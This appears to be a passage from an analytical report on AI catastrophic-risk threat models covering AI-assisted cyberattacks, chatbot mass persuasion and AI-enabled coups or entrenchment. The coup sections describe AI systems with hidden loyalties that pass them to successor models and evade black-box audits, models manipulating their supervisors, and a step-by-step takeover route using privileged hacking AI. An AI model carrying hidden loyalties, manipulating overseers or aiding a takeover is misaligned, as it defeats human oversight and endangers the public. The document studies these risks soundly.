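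Documented misuse is less informative about catastrophe. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of the first large-scale espionage campaign that AI carried out almost entirely on its own. Rodriguez and colleagues had already found real attackers using AI in several phases of their attacks. These cases confirm that some people will use AI to attack and that it can replace much of their labour. They do not establish that the attackers did more damage with AI than they would have done without it. Espionage also leaves the victim's systems running, so the campaign is evidence about access, spread and data theft, but not about destroying data or disrupting machinery.

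### From test networks to defended ones

AISI's cyber ranges start after the attacker has got in. AISI acknowledges that they have no staff watching the network, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Completing a range is therefore evidence about spreading through an undefended network, and the other steps of an attack need separate evidence.

The missing alarms could make a large difference. Suppose that an AI system completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time on a network without alarms. If each step had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that ended the attack, the success rate would fall to 43%. With a 5% chance per step, it would fall to 12%. Both figures assume that the system is no more careful when it is being monitored. A 12% success rate is still a serious threat if attempts take few resources, because an attacker who tried ten similar companies would have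 about a 72% chance of at least one success.

Better evidence would come from networks with real defenders. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British government's technology department (DSIT) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also warns that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding, and describes trials of leading AI systems in government cyber defence. Defensive trials will show what AI finds in real networks, which is useful to both attackers and defenders, but they will not show whether an attacker would get past the staff.

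The link from benchmarks to attacks is weaker still. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about SaferAI's method, the researchers conceded that the method's main limitation is probably its reliance on only two cybersecurity benchmarks. They used Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither is a good test of tricking people, negotiating a ransom or moving through a network.

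Turning a score into an ability level loses more information. On BountyBench, Murray and colleagues ranked 47 tasks by difficulty. The best system they knew of had solved five, numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whose ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had failed 12 of those 14 and found three much harder flaws, which might matter most to an attacker who needs only one way in. SaferAI's researchers are working on adding cyber ranges and incident records to their models.

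### How much defenders gain

Defenders can use the same AI systems to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. Murray and colleagues leave this out of their models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They may be right for a while, but their estimates describe only what happens if defenders don't use AI this way.

Finding a software flaw protects a system only once the fix is installed. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a 2024 survey of 150 respondents by the security company TXOne Networks about the computers that control industrial equipment. Only 15% of organisations applied software updates monthly or more often, and in most sectors they did so quarterly or less. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about interrupting operations. AI can help with the shortage of expertise, but a power station still has to schedule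 an interruption to update its software.

Halstead and Righetti asked respondents about giving trusted defenders unrestricted access four months before everyone else. The median respondent expected this to reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months would be enough. An organisation that updates quarterly would update only once or twice in that time, and could fix only flaws that someone had already found and repaired. The median respondent also expected safeguards on a system that stays under its developer's control to reduce the risk, mostly by hindering less skilled attackers.

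CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that every organisation using business software should strengthen its defences within months, with government helping to decide which flaws to repair first. Whether AI favours attackers or defenders probably depends on the target. A company that runs its own online service can repair a flaw the same day, but the safety of widely installed software, which is the worm model's central case, depends on millions of separate owners installing the repair.

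### Who would want to cause a catastrophe

Most criminals have no reason to want a catastrophic attack. Ransomware groups tend to set demands that the victim can afford, because a larger demand might put the company out of business. The experts gave this as one reason to expect little growth in ransoms. In Murray and colleagues' grid scenarios, the state wants to damage public confidence without provoking full-scale retaliation. In most of the nine models, the attackers' motives therefore limit the damage, even if AI makes larger attacks possible.

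Halstead and Righetti give the strongest evidence on the other side. From 1998 to 2005, when computers were much easier to attack, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected between thousands and tens of millions of systems. Better security ended this, and the recent major attacks have come from states. If hackers stopped only because creating such worms had become too difficult, AI could lead them to start again.

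The risk then depends mainly on how many people would act. Halstead and Righetti estimate from their survey that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. If a quarter of them could write an elite exploit, 2,500 to 25,000 people would have an ability that now belongs mainly to states. If one in 1,000 of these people were willing to release a destructive worm, there would be between 2 and 25 attackers. If one in 100,000 were willing, there would probably be none. Nobody has measured that fraction. The survey's respondents also disagreed widely about how willing states would be. A faction trying to seize power might have other reasons to attack.

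However, a cyberattack can cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, caused severe damage around the world even though its makers had tried to contain it. Analysts would miss this kind of attack if they asked only which actors want a global disaster. For worms, they also need to estimate how often attackers misjudge the spread, which less experienced attackers might do more often.

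### The lack of past catastrophes

Halstead and Righetti estimate that only one worm since 1998, NotPetya, caused around $10 billion in damage, and no cyberattack has come close to $100 billion. To assess larger attacks, analysts have to reason from what nearly happened, such as WannaCry spreading without its kill switch. This is reasonable, because Halstead and Righetti find that modest changes to the code of WannaCry and NotPetya could have made both attacks far worse. But this method assumes that changing one feature of a past attack would have left everything else the same, including how defenders responded.

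The record is also too short to estimate the baseline precisely. If the yearly probability of a $10 billion worm was constant, one such event in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023 is consistent with a probability anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. Tripling it would give anywhere from about 0.3% to 60%.

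## Mass persuasion

A computer worm can spread from one machine to millions without further effort by its maker. Opinions seldom spread that easily, so anyone who wants to use AI to sway a country has to influence a great many people. The assumed chain has six links:

- reach: a message or chatbot gets in front of people;
- attention: they read or talk for long enough for it to affect them;
- belief: some of them change their minds;
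- persistence: the change outlasts the conversation;
- action: they vote, give money, riot or stay at home because of it;
- aggregation: the individual actions add up to a catastrophe, such as a stolen election, mass violence or a public that no longer agrees on basic facts.

Researchers have studied the middle of this chain in large experiments. They know much less about the two ends.

### An invented election

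Suppose that a group uses chatbots to influence an election with 10 million voters. It draws 5% of them into a conversation and shifts the views of 10% of those. The shift lasts until polling day in 40% of cases, and 20% of the people with a lasting shift change their vote:

10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4,000 votes

If all 4,000 people switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 8,000 votes, or 0.08 percentage points. That would change the result only if the election were extremely close. Setting each rate to 100% in turn shows which one limits the effect most.

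| Step | Assumed rate | Votes changed if the rate were 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn into a conversation | 5% | 80,000 |
| Views shifted | 10% | 40,000 |
| Shift lasts | 40% | 10,000 |
| Vote changes | 20% | 20,000 |

The main constraint is getting people to talk to the chatbot. A chatbot that convinced everyone it spoke to would gain half as many votes as an ordinary one that spoke to everyone. The fading of the persuasive effect over time matters least in this example, and the group could largely avoid it by holding its conversations in the last week of the campaign. To decide an election that wasn't nearly tied, the group would have to reach far more people, talk to them repeatedly or concentrate on a few marginal districts. Its opponents would also have to lack an equally good chatbot.

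### How far a conversation shifts opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Their agreement moved by 9.4 points on average compared with people who had no such conversation. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These figures are not the share of people converted, since a 10-point average could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a long way.

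Giving the models personal information made them less than half a point more persuasive, which offers little support for the common fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each of them. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

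The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore avoid the safeguards on leading commercial systems without losing much persuasive power. It would still need suitable data, because the researchers trained their second model on more than 56,000 conversations whose effects had been measured.

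Models became somewhat less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to have been a by-product of persuasion, since telling another model to make up facts did not make it more persuasive.

A model can beat a control group and still be no more persuasive than a good human campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with five groups of people in three experiments on ten British policy issues. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

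| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Coaching narrowed the AI's lead, but the debaters' improvement over their earlier results was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its results matched those of the coached debaters.

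AI's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can supply, rather than from any hidden psychological technique. This advantage could still do harm, because participants suspected truthful partners of lying almost as often as inaccurate ones and so could not be relied on to filter out false claims. AI's speed is an advantage only in writing, and the experiments did not test speech or conversations between people who already know each other.

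### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

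About a seventh of AI's effect remained. If the hypothetical campaign relied on conversations held that long before the election, it would gain about 1,500 votes instead of 4,000. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear, because answers given out of politeness would be unlikely to persist for months.

These figures describe one conversation. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might forget each conversation and still move steadily towards its position, or might stop responding to familiar arguments. The researchers list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work, and the answer matters more for slow political change than for a single election.

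### From belief to action

People who change an opinion often do nothing about it. The 2026 study tested whether persuasion changes behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus after a conversation and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

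Google DeepMind tested whether its Gemini 3 Pro model could influence a wider range of actions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). The nine studies included 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another talked to a model with the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and a third read one-sided information cards. The researchers then asked participants to take steps such as signing a petition, donating to an invented non-profit or investing part of a bonus.

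On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but they did not significantly increase donations. On investments, AI affected both beliefs and the money people staked. It did worst on health, where it had no significant effect on behaviour. Results also differed widely between countries, especially between India and the other two, so results from British volunteers are a weak guide to elections elsewhere.

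In the DeepMind study, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its policy messages when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when not told to, but it changed people's views on policy about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in views. Counting manipulative messages would therefore give a developer a poor estimate of how many people a model could influence, and removing those messages would not remove the influence.

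None of these experiments included a real vote. Donating £1 or giving a signature is a small commitment, and participants in the DeepMind study took all the steps in the same session as the conversation. The 20% rate in the invented election is therefore a guess. Voters who are firmly loyal to a party may change their minds about a policy without considering the other candidate.

### Paid participants and ordinary life

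Most of these participants came from websites that pay people to take part in studies. In the 2026 study, the median persuasive conversation on policy lasted 14 minutes. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still get their fixed fee, but they continued for seven on average, which suggests that some found the discussion interesting. However, they had already agreed to take part in a study, unlike a voter scrolling through a phone.

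*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides the best estimate of what this difference means. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. In one experiment, both raised support for a policy on immigrants' tuition fees by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained five weeks later. These results are close to the 10% and 40% assumed for the invented election.

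The researchers then advertised on Meta's platforms, offering people $1 to take part in such a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, an advertisement shown to all 10 million voters would produce about 88,000 conversations instead of 500,000, and the campaign would change about 700 votes instead of 4,000.

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with conventional advertising. This comparison favours chatbots because the researchers assumed that video advertisements would be only 1% as effective in real life as in their survey, the lowest estimate among 12 experts, but did not reduce the chatbot's effect. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots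 did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing methods, although they tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind these chatbots could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. These companies already reach people without advertising, so they would avoid the main bottleneck. Suppose half of the 10 million voters discuss politics with the same chatbot, and a slight bias in its answers shifts only 2% of them instead of 10%. With the other rates unchanged, this would change 8,000 votes, twice as many as the openly persuasive campaign. Outsiders could look for such a bias by asking the chatbot the questions voters ask, but they might struggle to prove that it was deliberate.

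### Swarms of AI accounts

A group can also enter discussions that people already follow. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of swarms of AI agents that work together and imitate how people behave in groups. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) examines the danger for African countries and builds on their work to define a swarm more narrowly. Under this definition, the agents keep partly stable identities or roles, act on shared information, adapt to the response they get and pursue a common goal with some autonomy. This definition excludes ordinary networks of automated accounts and fake personas that people still largely direct.

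The number of staff has limited the size of earlier influence campaigns. If people still have to direct every persona, AI makes each employee more productive, but the campaign cannot grow much faster than its workforce. Agents that choose their own targets and change tactics without supervision would loosen that limit.

A swarm could affect two links in the chain by reaching people who would never click on an advertisement for a chatbot and by making an unpopular view look widely shared. For example, 200 accounts posing as parents, nurses and shopkeepers might, without winning any arguments, convince readers of a town's online forum that most of their neighbours distrust the local election office.

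The large persuasion experiments neither confirm nor refute this argument, because they tested one-on-one conversations. Akbulut and colleagues say their method only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. A swarm that relies on short posts may also lose some of the advantages measured in those experiments, since conversations in the 2025 study moved opinions 41% to 52% further than a 200-word message did. Platforms can also remove fake accounts or require users to prove who they are. Schroeder and colleagues themselves consider the eventual effect of swarms undecided.

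### Evidence from recent elections

Evidence from the 2025 and 2026 elections is much thinner than evidence from experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 2026 reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters and other members of the public. Their sources include a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election published by Convos, a company with an interest in the result, and a report on misuse by Anthropic. They also cite a study of how people on the social network X used a chatbot in political discussions during Portugal's 2025 elections.

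Such reports can establish that someone has begun the chain of steps. To find out whether the attempt changed an election, researchers would need to randomly choose which voters an AI system contacts, then compare their turnout or votes with those of other voters. Even a well-run test would miss covert campaigns, whose organisers have no reason to cooperate. The absence of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred, but it does not support claims that AI has already decided elections.

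### From changed minds to catastrophe

A persuasion campaign that swings an election by a few thousand votes is not a catastrophe by most definitions. Elections change governments regularly, and a narrow win obtained by deception leaves courts, opposition parties and the next election in place. The harm would be catastrophic only if the winners used their position to dismantle those institutions, as an authoritarian government might. The persuasion campaign would then be an early step in a longer pathway.

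The calculation is different for mass violence because a small number of people can start it. A campaign that reached 500,000 people would produce 50 attackers if it drove one in 10,000 to violence, but probably none if it drove one in a million. The experiments measure average shifts on questions such as tax or immigration, which are almost no help in estimating such rare reactions. Researchers also cannot ethically try to provoke these reactions, so Akbulut and colleagues limited their tests to minor decisions.

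The collapse of shared facts is the hardest of the three outcomes to model because it has no obvious starting event or end point. The experiments give some cause for concern, because the most persuasive settings produced many inaccurate claims and audiences failed to notice. But other experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them. The overall effect depends on what AI conversations replace. If they replace misleading advertisements and rumours, people could end up better informed.

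The three outcomes need separate models because a measure that helps with one may do little for another. For instance, limiting mass messaging in the week before a vote could protect an election, but it would not stop a chatbot from slowly misinforming its regular users.

### Whether persuasion belongs on the list

AI developers have made opposite decisions about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI's first framework, a trial version from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracked three categories and left out persuasion. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company's recent models had reached the "medium" level for persuasion.

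In its explanation, OpenAI said that its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and that it builds in safeguards to support this. The new framework also set stricter conditions for tracking a risk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion does not easily meet the last condition, since its effects build up slowly and mostly fade.

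Google moved in the other direction five months later, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Under the current text, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. It recommends the same security against theft for such a model as for one that reaches its cyberattack threshold, but advises against costlier protection because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk,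 requires them to assess harmful manipulation.

The case for leaving persuasion out of a severe-risk framework is that nobody has shown a complete route from a persuasive model to a catastrophe. Most people will not sit through a political conversation with a chatbot, the effects of one conversation mostly disappear within a year, and rival campaigns will respond. Election law, platform rules and ordinary product policies can deal with much of the remaining risk. Tracking too many risks may also draw attention away from dangers that leave no time to respond. OpenAI's earlier persuasion scores were also a poor basis for decisions. Chen and colleagues criticise its "medium" rating for the o1 model because it rested mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive a message was, which rarely match how much the message changes minds.

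Supporters of tracking persuasion can answer that a bad test is a reason to improve the test, and that one company's usage rules have no effect on a downloadable model that someone else has trained to persuade. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, is more reluctant to accept this change than many of the others, and argues that it is a mistake to defend only against dangers that one can describe in detail. Some of the worst routes to harm don't require reaching a mass audience. A model that could manipulate a head of government, or the staff who supervise the model, would need to persuade only a handful of people.

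Experiments published since OpenAI's decision have strengthened the case for measuring persuasion, because AI now persuades people in writing better than skilled human persuaders do. The experiments have not strengthened the claim that persuasion alone leads to catastrophe, since reach and aggregation remain largely untested. Developers could measure reach more easily than outside researchers can, because they know how many people discuss politics with their models and how often those people return. They could publish totals without revealing any individual conversation.

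## Authoritarian control

AI could help a small group seize power that nobody can take back, whereas voters can still remove a government that won an election through deception. AI could also help an existing government stay in power. Seizing power and keeping it begin differently and leave different evidence, so analysts need a separate model for each.

A takeover by a small group has five links:

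- capability: AI systems can do work that plotters now need people to do;
- control: a few people control those systems, and their opponents have nothing comparable;
- attempt: someone with that control decides to seize power;
- success: soldiers, courts, officials and the public fail to stop them;
- permanence: nobody can remove the new rulers.

Entrenchment by an existing government has four:

- monitoring: the government collects data on the population and uses AI to pick out likely opponents;
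- enforcement: it censors, arrests or otherwise punishes them;
- deterrence: people stop organising because they expect punishment;
- permanence: no election, protest or revolt can remove the government.

### Why rulers need other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case that AI could enable takeovers. It starts from the premise that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, so they keep some power whatever the law says.

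In a 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 46), Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that returned power to a more democratic government after discontent spread through society. He argues that sufficiently capable AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a regime lacks.

A tenth of the armed forces may be enough to carry out a coup if the rest don't know what their colleagues think. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the senior generals support it.

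This means a takeover would require less automation. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing military AI to stay passive as a precaution when the law is unclear could therefore help whoever acts first.

### Three risk factors

AI could give a leader a workforce that is loyal only to that leader. Forethought is most concerned about robots and drones that replace soldiers, but AI systems that replace civil servants would also remove people who might refuse an order or report it. This could happen without anyone planning it. If an army hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first, the robots would follow an illegal order in some situations.

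AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve one party while working for another. Forethought thinks that the heads of AI companies are best placed to create them. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that the armed forces use. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) built test models of this kind and found that auditors without access to the models' inner workings rarely detected the loyalty, although checks on the training data worked well.

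The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design, persuasion or hacking. Forethought expects rising costs, faster AI research and government centralisation to reduce the number of leading developers. Access could also narrow within each company. Many researchers now need the best models for their work, but if AI took over that work, only a few senior managers might still have access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a country or company could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation in its favour.

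These factors can reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to AI researchers could hide loyalties in AI systems that outsiders lack the skill to find. A secretly loyal system could also work at full ability only for its master, which would give him exclusive access to that ability even if everyone used the same product.

### Who could act

| Actor | How they might seize power | What would have to be true |
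|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Order automated forces to act, or remove checks on power one at a time | AI systems put the leader's orders above the law, or the courts and legislature lack AI as good as the leader's |
| Senior military officers | Use automated units, or hack the AI adviser that other officers trust | A few officers command many autonomous weapons, or most of the forces rely on one adviser |
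| Head of an AI company | Hide loyalties in systems that the state buys, or secretly build a robot force | The company is far ahead of its rivals, few people oversee its research, and auditors or officials notice nothing |

Most of Forethought's military routes require armed forces to have deployed autonomous weapons widely. The exception is a secret build-up of robots or drones, which requires factories that can run almost without people. A head of state can gradually remove checks on power without widely deployed autonomous weapons or such factories.

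The conditions in each row must all hold, but they are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over 20 years there is a 0.5 chance that AI becomes able to replace soldiers and a 0.4 chance that a particular country then deploys it widely. Suppose also that there is a 0.2 chance that one leader can command enough of it to seize power, a 0.1 chance that this leader wants to, and a 0.5 chance that nobody stops the attempt. Multiplying these gives 0.002, or 0.2%.

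However, leaders who want to seize power are also the most likely to arrange for the systems to obey them. If they gain sole command 80% of the time and other leaders do about 13% of the time, the average is still about 20%, but the risk rises to 0.8%. Forethought suggests that many people would try to seize power only if they happened to have an easy opportunity. If so, a rule that prevents sole command would reduce how many people try as well as how many could succeed.

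### The record of past coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides the standard dataset of coups. It includes open and illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

*coups and regimes*, an analysis of the updated data, finds 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. The data cover more than 12,000 country-years, so the average chance of an attempt in a given country is about 4% per year, and the chance of a successful one is about 2%. But eleven countries account for 154 of the attempts, and Davidson describes military coups in mature democracies as very rare. The world average would therefore be much too high a baseline for most rich democracies.

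The success rate of about 50% is also a poor estimate of how often plots succeed, because the data exclude conspiracies that the authorities stopped before anyone acted. A separate dataset from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois includes them. The totals may change, since Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that they would soon revise their data substantially.

More seriously, the definition leaves out two of the three actors in Forethought's argument. A head of state who shuts down the legislature has not unseated the executive, and the head of an AI company is usually not part of the state. For example, the dataset records 13 coup attempts in Venezuela, all of which failed, but Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of a democracy that an elected leader turned into an autocracy. Analysts who want a baseline for this kind of takeover need data on democratic backsliding,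 the gradual removal of checks on a leader's power.

Company leaders have no comparable record. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians led only a few. This is some reason to doubt that a chief executive could take over a country, but those civilians did not have AI systems that could do the work of soldiers.

### Military automation

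There is limited evidence that armed forces are becoming automated enough for a takeover. In April 2025, Forethought acknowledged that military AI systems were designed to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law. It also judged that autonomous systems were not yet widespread enough for someone to stage a coup by hacking them.

Forethought expects competition between armed forces to change this, especially if AI speeds up weapons research. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Even at that price, robots would need significant technical progress before they could do everything a soldier does, as Forethought agrees. A threat model should therefore treat forecasts of military automation as highly uncertain and include at least one route to authoritarian control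 that does not depend on it.

### Claude Mythos and exclusive access

The May 2026 post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that exclusive access to AI has become a more immediate concern. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release to the public, but gave access to its own staff, a small set of customers and the partners in Project Glasswing. These partners, which include Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The post describes the decision as responsible, but objects that a private company made it without agreed rules or democratic accountability.

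The post describes a coup that would not need autonomous weapons:

1. A small group gets early or privileged access to AI that is good at hacking.
2. The group finds weaknesses in politically important infrastructure.
3. It times an attack to coincide with a crisis, such as a disputed election or a struggle over succession.
4. The disruption weakens public trust and makes it harder for institutions to coordinate.
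5. The group uses its political or security connections to claim authority.
6. Defenders struggle because only some of them have the necessary AI and information.

The post argues that Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible. The model's results in hacking tests support this, although those tests used undefended networks. The post offers no comparable evidence for the later steps, in which disruption becomes political power. A blackout during a disputed election could also lead people to rally behind the existing government. One reader, who claims to be a hacker, commented that motivated people with ordinary tools can already break into important systems. The reader added that exploits are rarely pivotal, and that when attackers do need one, a publicly available one is often good enough. If that is right, a model like Mythos may add less to the early steps than its test results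 suggest.

The post also combines two worries that call for different responses. One is that a few people with exclusive access to a powerful model may use it against everyone else. The other is that wide access lets more groups attempt an attack, though none of them would have the model to itself. The post predicts that rivals will catch up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close in hacking tests, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra followed in September, so the period when a single company had exclusive access seems to have been brief. But a legislature or court still needs permission from a developer or the executive to use such models without restrictions.

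Readers of the post suggested that the first AI-enabled takeovers might happen in fragile states, citing features such as weak state capacity, dependence on a few pieces of digital infrastructure and poor civilian control of the army. This scenario would be useful to model because coups already happen in such countries, which would give analysts a baseline. Such a takeover would be less catastrophic than one in a country that leads in AI, which Forethought fears could give the plotters effective control over the rest of the world.

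### Surveillance and repression

The evidence for entrenchment is better because governments already use AI for surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines facial recognition in China. Its data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

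Local security agencies bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, with the largest increase in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. Because governments buy the technology where they expect trouble, simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether it worked. The researchers instead used weather conditions that make unrest more likely regardless of what the police have bought. Such weather led to less unrest where security agencies already had more AI than where they had less. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from local wealth or technical skill.

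Security agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This is the most direct support for Forethought's premise, because it suggests that a government can already replace some of the people it relies on for control, though far from all of them.

The study also found a feedback loop. Two years after a company won its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, it was producing about 49% more software, including commercial products. Such companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore funded better technology, some of which other countries could buy. A threat model that treated the quality of surveillance as fixed would leave out this effect.

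Beraja and colleagues measured local unrest in China, under a government that was already authoritarian. Their results support the links from monitoring to deterrence, but do not show that the regime has become impossible to remove. They also do not claim that China's political stability is mainly due to AI.

Democracies use similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. These included American number-plate readers and British vans with live facial recognition. The researchers had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between types of regime, but they found the same ones in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations:

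- police and security agencies gained access to data that governments had collected for administration;
- gaps in regulation left misuse unpunished;
- staff did not follow the procedures that were supposed to ensure human oversight;
- systems recorded traits that identify members of vulnerable groups.

The study is better evidence of how such systems work than of how often they lead to authoritarian rule. Its six systems were chosen because they already fitted a category of authoritarian AI and had enough public documentation, so they are not a representative sample. The finding about divided responsibility is still useful for threat modelling. When a company runs the cameras, a city owns the data and the police make the arrests, each can blame the others. An analyst who looked only for centralised control would miss such a system.

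The concern that AI could enable selective law enforcement rests mostly on argument, not empirical evidence. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could check every tax return and business licence belonging to its opponents while ignoring its supporters. Each decision could be legal, so courts might find it hard to stop the selective enforcement.

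### How long such a regime could last

Authoritarian regimes usually face threats from within. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites a dataset in which coups account for more than half of the roughly 145 times that leaders lost power irregularly between 1945 and 2015. If AI systems replaced the officers and officials who might stage a coup, they would remove the most common way that these leaders lost power. They could also make strikes useless by doing the strikers' work.

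Surveillance that merely reduces protest is weak evidence that a regime will be permanent. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. If AI halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to 28%, but a 95% chance would require a yearly risk of only 0.1%. The regime would also have to survive economic failure, foreign pressure, disputes among its leaders and the ruler's death. Forethought argues that AI could even preserve a ruler's goals far into the future, but that would require AI systems to stay loyal and effective for decades without human support.

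### Would anyone be able to stop it?

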